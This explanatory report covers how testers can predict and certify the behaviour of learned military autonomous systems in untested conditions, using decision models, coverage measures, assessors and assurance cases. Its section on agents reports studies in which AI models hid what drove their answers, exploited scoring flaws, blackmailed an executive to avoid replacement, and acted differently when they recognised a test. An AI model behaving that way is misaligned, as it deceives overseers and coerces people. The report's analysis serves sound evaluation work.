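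Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to compare two sets of data and predict how well a learned system will perform. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) calls the measure set difference combinatorial coverage. If S_t is the set of all combinations of t factor values in the old data, and T_t is the corresponding set for the new data, the measure is

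|T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|

which is the share of the new combinations that are absent from the old data. It is 0 if the old data contain them all and 1 if they contain none.

Suppose a mission will take place in a forest, in low contrast and at long range. Testers have tried low contrast at long range and forests at long range, but never low contrast in a forest. One of the three pairs is new, so the measure is 1/3 for pairs. If they had tried all three pairs but never all three conditions together, the measure would be 0 for pairs and 1 for triples.

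*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that supports the focus on pairs. Researchers trained a robot on 16 of 64 possible tasks, chosen so that every pair of instruction values appeared exactly once. It succeeded in 78.2 per cent of trials on tasks outside the training set. A robot trained on all 64 tasks succeeded in 78.6 per cent overall. Robots trained on small sets that included every value but not every pair performed poorly on new tasks.

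The robot's result depended on what was in its training data, so military testers would need access to that data, not just their own test records, to calculate the relevant measure. The coverage difference includes only listed factors, so even a value of zero gives no reassurance about a cue that nobody has listed. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) addresses part of this problem for image classifiers by using learned features that separate the classes more clearly.

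A decision model makes coverage much easier. If only three of the ten factors affect the system's choices, there are 5^3 = 125 combinations to consider instead of almost ten million. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) calls this smaller number the effective size of the state space. It also proposes a way to estimate how much of a system's use falls in conditions with too little data, based on a statistical method called Good–Turing. In its simplest form, the method divides the number of conditions seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 40 conditions appear once each in 1,000 recorded missions, about 4 per cent of similar future missions will meet a condition not in the records.

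### What behaviour alone can establish

Without a decision model, testers have only the system's past behaviour, and its overall success rate is consistent with a wide range of predictions. If a system failed in 10 per cent of trials and 20 per cent of the trials were in low contrast, its failure rate in low contrast could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits of this kind for the choices of an AI agent. They assume that:

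- the agent chooses as if it had an internal model of causes and effects and picked the option with the highest expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- in the observed environment, this internal model correctly predicts the effects of each option, a property they call grounding;
- observers see the agent's inputs, its choices and the resulting utility, but nothing inside the agent.

Someone then changes the environment by fixing a condition at the value z, and the agent's internal model takes the change into account. Observers can rule out option b in a situation c if, for some other option a,

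E_a[Y | c, z] P_a(c, z) / [P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z)] − (E_b[Y | c, z] P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)) / [P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)] > 0

Y is the utility, and the subscripts show which option the agent took. The first fraction is the lowest utility that option a could have in the new environment, given the data, and the second is the highest that option b could have. If the difference is not positive, there are two internal models that fit all the observed behaviour but lead to opposite choices.

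Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Its owners want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. In the existing data, 40 per cent of patients naturally had that blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so the system would seem certain to choose treatment 1.

But nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent of patients would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. If treatment 1 would fail for all of them and treatment 0 would work for all of them, treatment 1 would succeed in 40 per cent of patients overall and treatment 0 in 80 per cent (20 + 60). In the opposite case, treatment 1 would succeed in 100 per cent and treatment 0 in 20 per cent. Treatment 1's advantage could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points, so observers can't tell which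 treatment is better.

With the same success rates, observers could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two-thirds of patients had that blood pressure naturally. If the condition is equally common under both options, they can rule out an option this way only if the condition occurs in more than half of the data. This is discouraging for testers because they usually want predictions about rare conditions.

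Looser assumptions widen the range further. If the system's internal probabilities may differ from the real ones by up to 0.1 in total, the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the system pursues a different goal that agrees with the intended one in at least 90 per cent of successes, the limit is −0.64. If observers know that something has changed but not how, past behaviour does not rule out any value.

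Two kinds of evidence narrow the range of possible performance in untested conditions. The first is the system's behaviour in several environments where experimenters set some of the conditions themselves. Testers therefore learn more by deliberately setting a factor than by collecting records in which it happened to vary. The second is knowledge of the causal structure, for instance that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery.

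The theorems apply to agents whose internal models register the change. The car at the cliff had no such model, so the theorems may be too optimistic for many military systems. They also concern only behavioural data, so testers who can examine a system's internal signals may be able to do better.

### Why an agent that adapts must have a causal model

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent has an internal causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give a reason to expect one in any agent that adapts well. They measure adaptation by regret, the utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. They prove that an agent whose regret stays low across a large set of changes to the environment must have learned an approximate causal model of what determines its utility. When regret is small, the model's errors shrink in proportion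 to it, and an agent with no regret must have the exact model.

The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose a classifier reports whether a vehicle is hostile and receives a utility of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In its usual environment, an unknown share θ of vehicles is hostile. Experimenters tell it that they have replaced a randomly chosen share m of the vehicles with friendly ones. The best answer for an unidentified vehicle is "hostile" if (1 − m)θ is more than one half. If the classifier switches to "friendly" at m = 0.375, then θ = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. By repeating this with different changes, the experimenters can work out the probabilities and the direction of cause and effect.

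Richens and Everitt also tested this on 1,000 randomly generated simulated environments, each with two hidden variables, to measure how the errors grow with regret. Their theorems apply to decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classification, but not to those that do, such as driving or flying. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends the result to decisions that affect the environment.

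For testers, the result means that an adaptable system contains a causal model they could in principle recover. But good test results in familiar conditions don't show that a system has such a model, because the theorem requires low regret across many changes, and testers are still trying to find out whether the system meets that requirement.

### Predicting success without a decision model

An assessor is a separate model trained on a system's past results to predict whether the system will succeed at a new task. It doesn't need an account of how the system makes decisions. Most recent work on assessors concerns language models.

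*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a method called ADeLe. The researchers had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, on how much they demand of 18 abilities, such as attention or logical reasoning. They used the results of 15 language models to build an ability profile for each one. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers then trained an assessor for each model that uses a question's demand ratings, and a rating of how hard its answer is to guess, to predict whether the model will succeed.

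An assessor's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ADeLe assessor averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on kinds of task left out of its training data and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were left out. An assessor that read the questions directly also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks but only 0.69 on new benchmarks, where one based on simple word statistics scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. For o1, the most accurate language model in the study, the ADeLe assessor's score dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

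The study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft researchers, reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. In the 2025 version of the study, the AUROC of the predictions for these two models was 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks but 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks, so the 88 per cent figure probably describes familiar tasks.

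Assessors for AI agents show a similar drop. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict whether a coding agent will complete a task from

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty, estimated from features such as the task's description and its reference solution. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, estimate difficulty for 17 agent benchmarks and check whether they rank the tasks within each one correctly. Their measure is rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

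| Predictor | Measure | New tasks, familiar benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe, average of 15 language models | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Ge and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | AUROC | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ge and colleagues, GSO | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Krsteski and Meyer, 17 benchmarks | Rank correlation | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The AUROC figures can make predictions look better than they are. Krsteski and Meyer gave every task the same difficulty and still got an AUROC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised this to 0.806. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that a predictor can also score well by identifying hard tasks, without predicting which attempts at a given task will fail. Such a predictor could help a commander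 decide whether to assign a mission, but not when to interrupt one.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual success rates, matters more than ranking for planning a mission. ADeLe's predictions were well calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. Predictions that well calibrated would be useful for many purposes if they could be made for a vehicle. But these results are only for language models, and ADeLe's scales don't fully cover navigation and exclude robotics.

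An assessor for the drone would also need ratings of each scene's contrast, and testers would have to know to include them. Without those ratings, its predictions could be wrong in the same way as the 90 per cent estimate. Still, assessors and decision models can be useful together. Krsteski and Meyer found that large gaps between predicted and observed difficulty can expose tasks that are impossible, or that an agent has met before. Testers could look for similar gaps in a drone's results, because scenes that turn out much harder than the assessor predicted may share a cue missing from the decision model.

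## Why the inference fails for learned systems

A prediction about untested conditions comes true only if the system keeps using the information specified in the decision model, in the way the model describes. With a rule-based system, predictions usually fail because nobody wrote a rule for the situation, or because the rule set is too large for anyone to work through. Rule-based systems still have two properties that testers can't count on in learned systems: a program built twice from the same rules behaves the same way both times, and its rules don't change until somebody edits them.

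### Identical training, different behaviour

A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training a network, such as its starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two networks trained with different seeds can score the same on data similar to their training data and still have learned different functions, because the data don't determine which of many adequate functions training produces. Researchers call this underspecification.

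In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. They also took a larger network already trained on a huge image collection and fine-tuned it 30 times. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, on damaged versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

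| Test images | Standard network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 standard copies are about half a point apart on ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on damaged ones. Even with similar average scores, two standard copies disagreed on 50.9 per cent of the images in ObjectNet, compared with 24.5 per cent of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

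Underspecification can occur even in a formula with two unknowns. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people I changes according to

dI/dt = β (I/N) S − I/D

where β is the transmission rate, D is the number of days an infection lasts, S is the number of people still susceptible and N is the population. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early data reveal that difference but neither β nor D. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a rate of 0.2 a day. In the first case, 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak. In the second, it is under 5 per cent. More early data would hardly help to choose between them, but an outside fact would, such as how long patients stay infectious. For a machine, knowledge of the design can play the same part.

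The problem persists. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a released speech recogniser six times, using the same starting weights and recordings each time. On new recordings of the same kind, the six versions' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 percentage points. The version with the lowest error rate on the first test had the highest on Common Voice.

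The usual error bars understated how much the error rate varied between versions of the recogniser. For the group of speakers it served worst, the rate varied by 4.68 points between versions, but the 95 per cent interval calculated from a single version was only 1.76 points wide. That interval accounts for the choice of test recordings but not the choice of seed. Roughly doubling the training speech and making it more varied reduced the differences in most comparisons, but training for more passes over the same speech did not.

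More testing under the original conditions may not help. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to imitate one expert at driving a simulated taxi, which has to deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. They used a model checker, a program that works out every situation a system can reach, and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed five jobs.

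The researchers gave five of those networks more jobs. At seven jobs, one network always succeeded, two never did, and the other two succeeded 94 and 18 per cent of the time. Trials with five jobs could not have revealed these differences. Saliency scores showed that the networks ranked their inputs differently, but the researchers left open whether such rankings could predict which network would succeed with more jobs. A majority vote among the five networks always succeeded at seven jobs but never at eight, although one of the networks alone succeeded 23 per cent of the time at eight.

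A decision model applies to only one set of weights, so testers need to examine the copy that will go into service. They can also ask the developer to train several copies and list the conditions in which they disagree. Those conditions make good test points because the training data did not determine what the system should do there. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the copies may have learned the same wrong cue.

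### The Air Force's target recogniser

A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not everywhere, such as the rising ground for the car that drives off a cliff. A US Air Force test from 2021 looks like an example, though the evidence is thin. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an account of the test by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest *Ukraine defense* (13 December 2021) also carried the story.

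An experimental program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to Simpson, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but the program's own confidence in its answers was 90 per cent.

Simpson gave a rough spoken figure, without the number of trials. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so nobody can tell from his account which change made the program less accurate, or whether it had relied on a shortcut. Three factors with two values each make eight combinations, and he described two. Trials of the other six would have shown which change mattered. The case does show that a system's confidence can stay high while its accuracy collapses. A commander who ignored every answer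 below, say, 80 per cent confidence would probably have acted on most of the errors.

Simpson blamed the training data. Armed forces often have plenty of overhead imagery but few images from other angles, and Russian or Chinese missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians, so the obvious remedy of collecting more varied images is difficult. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images, which may contain their own shortcuts.

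Porter and colleagues agree in principle that someone should check training data for bias, but they see no clear way for the Pentagon to do it at scale. It can't send classified images to crowds of online workers, as companies do with their own images. An automatic checker would need checking too, and if the department already had a program it trusted to label the images, it might as well use that program instead of training a new one.

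Chance also affects how heavily a network relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of a language model that rates how similar two sentences are. The versions' ratings matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But some versions linked professions to gender much more than others did, and the correlation between those links and real employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Testers can read a written rule, like the one that misclassified the Tornado, but they have to check each version of a network for a shortcut, even after finding another version free of it.

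### Simplified models that match only on familiar data

Testers who fit a decision tree to a network, or study the main patterns in its activations, replace the network with a simpler model. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such models still match the network in new conditions.

Researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to close brackets in the right order. The training examples had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, the network has to find the latest opening bracket that is still unmatched. It does this through attention, which scores the earlier symbols and draws mainly on those with the highest scores. The researchers simplified the vectors used to compute these scores by keeping only the few directions in which the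 vectors varied most.

The simplified network with four directions made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified version often differed from it, so a tester relying on the simplified version would have underrated the original. Another simplification put all the attention on the highest-scoring symbol. This version did slightly better than the original when brackets were nested more than ten deep, so testers relying on it would have overrated the original.

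The researchers found a similar gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java programs. They simplified one attention component at a time, and the most sensitive one seemed to copy words from earlier in the program. After they simplified it, the network's predictions for repeated words matched the original network's 75 per cent of the time in Java, but as little as 61 per cent of the time in programming languages it had never seen. More deeply nested Java produced no such gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues to the right bracket. The gap was largest where the network had to use one specific piece of information precisely. All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

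The likely cause is that simplification keeps whatever is prominent in familiar data. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two strongest directions in its activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. In an unfamiliar case, the network may depend on a minor direction that simplification removes.

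Other kinds of simplified model have the same weakness. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear formula to a network that predicts house prices. The formula remained faithful to the network for the tenth of homes in the highest-income areas, but its fidelity collapsed for the tenth in the lowest-income areas, where the network's behaviour was highly nonlinear. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the problem for sparse autoencoders and proposes a way to adjust for it. When the input changes, for example to another language, the network starts to use directions that the autoencoder never learned.

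High fidelity is a warning sign for testers when it has been measured only in the conditions used to build the surrogate, as it was for Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI, recommends testing an interpretation under controlled changes that leave the supposed mechanism intact but break competing shortcuts. A correct interpretation should still predict the behaviour after these changes.

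Testers can also use the surrogate only to find conditions worth testing, then run the network itself under those conditions. They need no surrogate for a short set of rules, but if there are thousands, they will probably work from a summary, which can omit an important rule.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

A system can keep its skills in a new setting but apply them to the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

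During training, the agent earned the same reward whether its goal was to reach the coin or to reach the end. In another of the researchers' games, an agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce in training, so picking one up was always useful. When keys were plentiful, the agent kept collecting more than it could use.

This failure is harder to spot than a loss of skill. A drone that can't cope with fog will wander or crash, which observers will notice, but a drone with the wrong goal still flies well and looks purposeful. If it learned to find missile launchers in places where they always stood at the end of a track, it may fly to the end of every track and ignore a launcher in a field. For such choices, a decision model has to include the system's goal as well as what it perceives.

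Testers can read the goal written into a rule-based system and object if it is a bad one, such as "go to the end of the track". The goal a learned system has acquired isn't written down, so they have to run trials in which the possible goals lead to different actions. Developers can also include such situations in training. When the CoinRun researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. They could do this only because they knew that the coin's position mattered. They had created the ambiguity themselves, in simple games, so the experiments prove that the failure can happen but don't measure how common it is in machines built for real work.

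### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Some failures occur in such a small part of the operational space that ordinary testing will almost never find them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games, although it played badly by normal standards.

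The adversary won by luring KataGo into surrounding a small group of enemy stones, then surrounding KataGo's ring of stones in turn. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring. People have learned this tactic and, without a computer's help, used it to beat strong Go programs.

Suppose such a position comes up once in a million ordinary games. Testers who play 10,000 ordinary games have a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, but an opponent who knows about it can aim for it in every game. In war, too, the enemy chooses many of the conditions, so a long run of successes in ordinary trials gives little assurance that a system will work in combat.

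Later defences helped only partly. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three programs: a version of KataGo trained on positions from the attack, another trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a Go program with a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of their games against the three programs respectively, mostly with new variations on the ring. Go should be an easy case for the defence, because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and developers can simulate as many games as their computing resources allow.

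An enemy may also need only one gap to exploit written rules. A programmer who closes that gap can work out which situations the new rule covers, but the developers of the Go programs had no comparable way to check whether the programs had learned the general lesson from the new training or only the examples.

The practical response for military systems is to have a separate team search for failures and report how hard it searched as well as what it found. The attackers in the Go experiments could query the network they were training against, as an enemy might after capturing a machine. Porter and colleagues expect new exploits to keep appearing, so they want testers to estimate how quickly an adversary could develop one and how quickly the developers could counter it.

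### Systems that change after the test

Soldiers may use a different version of a system from the one testers studied. Some systems keep learning in use, and the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems calls their test results only a "snapshot". In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross brown ground. A system that keeps learning can also lose its training for rare but important situations because it learns mostly from common ones.

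Porter and colleagues advised the Pentagon in 2020 not to pursue systems of this kind for the time being. Such systems may change for the better or for the worse, so testers would have to check them continuously. The benefit was also doubtful. A team of video-game programs from the AI company OpenAI needed 10,000 years of play to reach a level that takes a person about 10,000 hours, nearly 9,000 times as long. A simulation can compress those years, but a machine in the field gains experience only in real time.

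The guidebook is more open to learning in use, because a system that never adapts gives the enemy a fixed target. Porter and colleagues' alternative addresses much of that concern. Machines record unfamiliar situations, developers check the recordings and periodically retrain the system, and testers examine each new version before the whole fleet receives it. If a programme requires learning in use, Porter and colleagues suggest that each unit regularly run simple diagnostic tests, that a specialist run more detailed ones less often, and that periodic upgrades return all the machines to one tested version.

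Periodic retraining keeps changes under control, but it can still invalidate the decision model. Ginjala and colleagues' six speech recognisers had the same data and starting weights but still differed on unfamiliar speech. Testers should therefore treat the old decision model as a hypothesis about the new version. If they want 59 correct predictions in a row after every monthly update to rule out an error rate of 5 per cent, they need at least 708 trials a year.

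When programmers edit a rule, testers can compare the old and new text and trace which parts of the system use it. Retraining may shift millions of weights slightly, and testers couldn't work out what to retest from a list of those changes. A relatively easy first step is to run the old and new versions on the same recorded inputs and examine every case where they differ. Testers don't need to know the right answers for this, but the comparison covers only recorded situations.

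A system that stays the same can also end up outside its tested conditions if its mission changes. The guidebook mentions a vehicle designed for marked American roads that the military later needs in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left, or on unmarked roads.

### Agents that explain themselves

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act. The written reasons may leave out what actually caused the choice, so they may be an inaccurate decision model of the system.

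In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether language models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25 per cent of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

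The researchers also trained models in artificial settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

In d = g(u), the hint was part of u, but the written account of u usually omitted it. Written reasoning is still a useful source of candidate models, especially for tasks too long to solve without working step by step. Testers need to check it like any other candidate, by changing both information it mentions and information it doesn't, to see which changes affect the choice.

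A more awkward problem arises if an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Signs of a test are present in every trial and absent in real use, so ordinary trials can't separate their effect from that of the rest of the situation. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional company that was about to replace it, and could prevent this by blackmailing an executive. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers sorted the runs by these statements afterwards, so the difference doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour.

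Two other studies from 2025 come closer to showing a cause. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, the model's output included remarks that it might be being tested in about 13 per cent of the conversations from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to such remarks, misbehaviour became more common in some tests.

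OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their test scenarios fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the training also made the model more likely to recognise when it was being tested, and the researchers found that recognising a test reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

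Written rules can also detect a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only then. Investigators could find those instructions in the code, but testers of a language model have to rely on trials that closely resemble real work, records from actual use, and experiments on the model's internal signals, like Anthropic's. Realistic trials are difficult on a military test range because the targets, instruments and safety procedures differ from those of a real mission.

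### How far better designs and tools can help

Larger networks trained on more data are less fragile. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, the larger classifier was almost three times as accurate as the standard one on pixelated images. Two copies of it disagreed on 25.3 per cent of ObjectNet images, half the rate for the standard network. But copies of the larger classifier varied more than copies of the standard one on low-contrast images, so testers would still need to check each copy in the conditions that matter for its mission.

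A modular design prevents some of these failures. If written rules choose the goal and a network only recognises objects, the machine can't learn the wrong goal as the CoinRun agent did. But the network may still have learned a shortcut, or may fail in a rare case that an enemy can find. The design therefore helps most with choosing goals and routes and least with perception, where the Air Force's recogniser failed.

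The most direct remedy for a shortcut or a confounded goal is to train the system on cases where the cues conflict, as the CoinRun experiments showed. Developers can do this only for conflicts they have thought of, but testers can find more, because each failed prediction may reveal another cue to vary in the next round of training. Testers then need new test conditions, since the old ones have become training data.

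Research on interpreting the internal workings of neural networks offers the best prospect of predicting their behaviour in new conditions before testing them there. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks that a network could solve perfectly by following any of several rules. The rules gave different answers only on new kinds of input. Using only each network's attention patterns on familiar inputs, the researchers successfully predicted which rule it would follow on the new ones.

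This is the inference testers want, and it succeeded where accuracy on familiar data was uninformative. But when the researchers disabled the parts of the network that produced a pattern, they found that the pattern sometimes suppressed the rule it predicted. The pattern reliably indicated the rule without causing it. Testers could use such an indicator without a correct decision model, as long as the relationship holds. If it stops holding for a new design, they will have no explanation to rely on instead.

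*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) concludes that predicting behaviour on new kinds of data from a network's internals may be possible, but that detecting failures to generalise remains a significant challenge. To use Li and colleagues' approach on a vehicle, a developer would probably have to train many versions of the network for the same task and try them in the new conditions, to learn which internal patterns go with which behaviour. That would be expensive for a single machine, but worthwhile for a fleet whose software the developer retrains every few months, because testers could screen each new version before live trials.

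## Using the model in certification

Certification is a decision by an authorized person that a system is acceptable for a stated use. That person has to accept both a set of test results and an inference about untested situations. An assurance case puts the inference in writing as a claim about the system, the evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects the two. The decision model belongs mainly in the argument because it gives a reason to apply test results to untested conditions.

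### A case for one task

The table sets out a hypothetical case for a mine clearer whose network identifies buried objects.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On dry, open ground, by day or night, the machine misses fewer than 1 per cent of metal-cased mines. |
| Evidence from trials | In daylight, it missed none of 299 such mines that testers had buried at random spots on dry, open ground. |
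| Evidence for the decision model | Design records show that the network receives data only from a metal detector and a ground-penetrating radar. In trials with conflicting cues, it responded to metal and width and ignored disturbed soil. |
| Argument | The trials support the claim for daylight. They also apply at night, because neither sensor depends on light and the network therefore receives the same information. |
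| Approval lapses if | Developers change the weights or a sensor; soil moisture exceeds the highest value in the trials; the enemy starts to use mines with little metal; or engineers who follow the machine find four missed mines in a batch of 100. |

Without the decision model, testers would need another 299 trials to extend the claim from daylight to night. The model lets them skip most of those trials, provided the argument is sound.

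A reviewer who knows what the network uses can see that it may receive different information at night after all, because dew wets the soil and wet soil weakens the radar signal. The moisture limit in the last row deals with this, but it would also keep the machine idle on many nights. A few trials on dewy ground would show whether testers can relax the limit.

Each condition under which certification lapses corresponds to a way the argument could fail. New weights may change the function g, a new sensor or damp soil may change the information u, and a new type of mine is not covered by the evidence. The limit on missed mines guards against unforeseen errors. If the true miss rate were 1 per cent, four or more misses in a batch of 100 would occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

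Someone has to watch for these events. Richard and colleagues propose that where testers can't produce evidence, the approving authority should set expiry conditions and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They treat the decision to field a system that changes in service as a continuing one. They also separate the two roles. Testers describe how the system behaves, and the authority weighs that description against military need, cost and schedule.

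### Approving one task at a time

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems includes task-based certification among its methods, in which the authority approves particular tasks in particular conditions. An army may similarly qualify a soldier to drive a truck but not to handle explosives. The authority might approve the mine clearer to choose a path on open ground and to identify metal-cased mines in dry soil, but not to work in forests.

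Testers can then add a task without reopening the whole case, as long as the tasks don't depend on each other, which they can check in the decision model. Suppose the path planner steers around every object that the identification network labels a mine. If developers retrain the network and it labels more stones as mines, the planner may take long detours or find no path at all, even though the planner itself hasn't changed. Approval for both identification and path planning should therefore lapse when the network changes.

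Porter and colleagues at IDA proposed fielding a system in stages, with the authority approving the least risky capability first. The system uses that capability in service and records what it would have done with the others. The mine clearer might begin by pointing out suspicious objects to engineers, who still examine every object themselves. It would also record which objects it would have declared harmless.

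Suppose the engineers find 900 mines in six months, and the machine would have declared three of them harmless. Testers could then be 95 per cent confident that the machine would declare fewer than 1 per cent of mines harmless in the conditions it met. No soldier would have relied on its answers during those six months. Testers can also use the records to test the decision model, by working out what it predicts for each recorded object before they look at what the machine chose.

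Recording the machine's decisions without acting on them works well for identification, because the engineers do the same thing whatever the machine records, but less well for choices that affect what happens next. If the machine would have gone left around a ditch but the operator drove it right, the record can't show where the left-hand route would have led. An enemy also has little reason to attack a capability that is not yet in use, so a good record from this period may not last once the capability is switched on.

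### What the American rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It does not apply to mines or to unarmed platforms such as a mine clearer, but it would apply to the sentinel robot that shoots enemies who come too close.

The directive requires realistic testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt to it. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

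A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. These triggers are like the conditions under which an assurance case lapses. To judge whether retraining has changed a network's algorithm enough to require a new review, officials would need to know whether the network still makes its choices in the same way.

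The directive comes closest to requiring a decision model in a clause that calls for designs with appropriate technology and data sources that the relevant people can inspect, audit and explain. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, noted that the clause was new in 2023 and connected it to the rise of deep learning, whose systems are often hard to explain (CNAS, 2023). The directive also repeats the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates.

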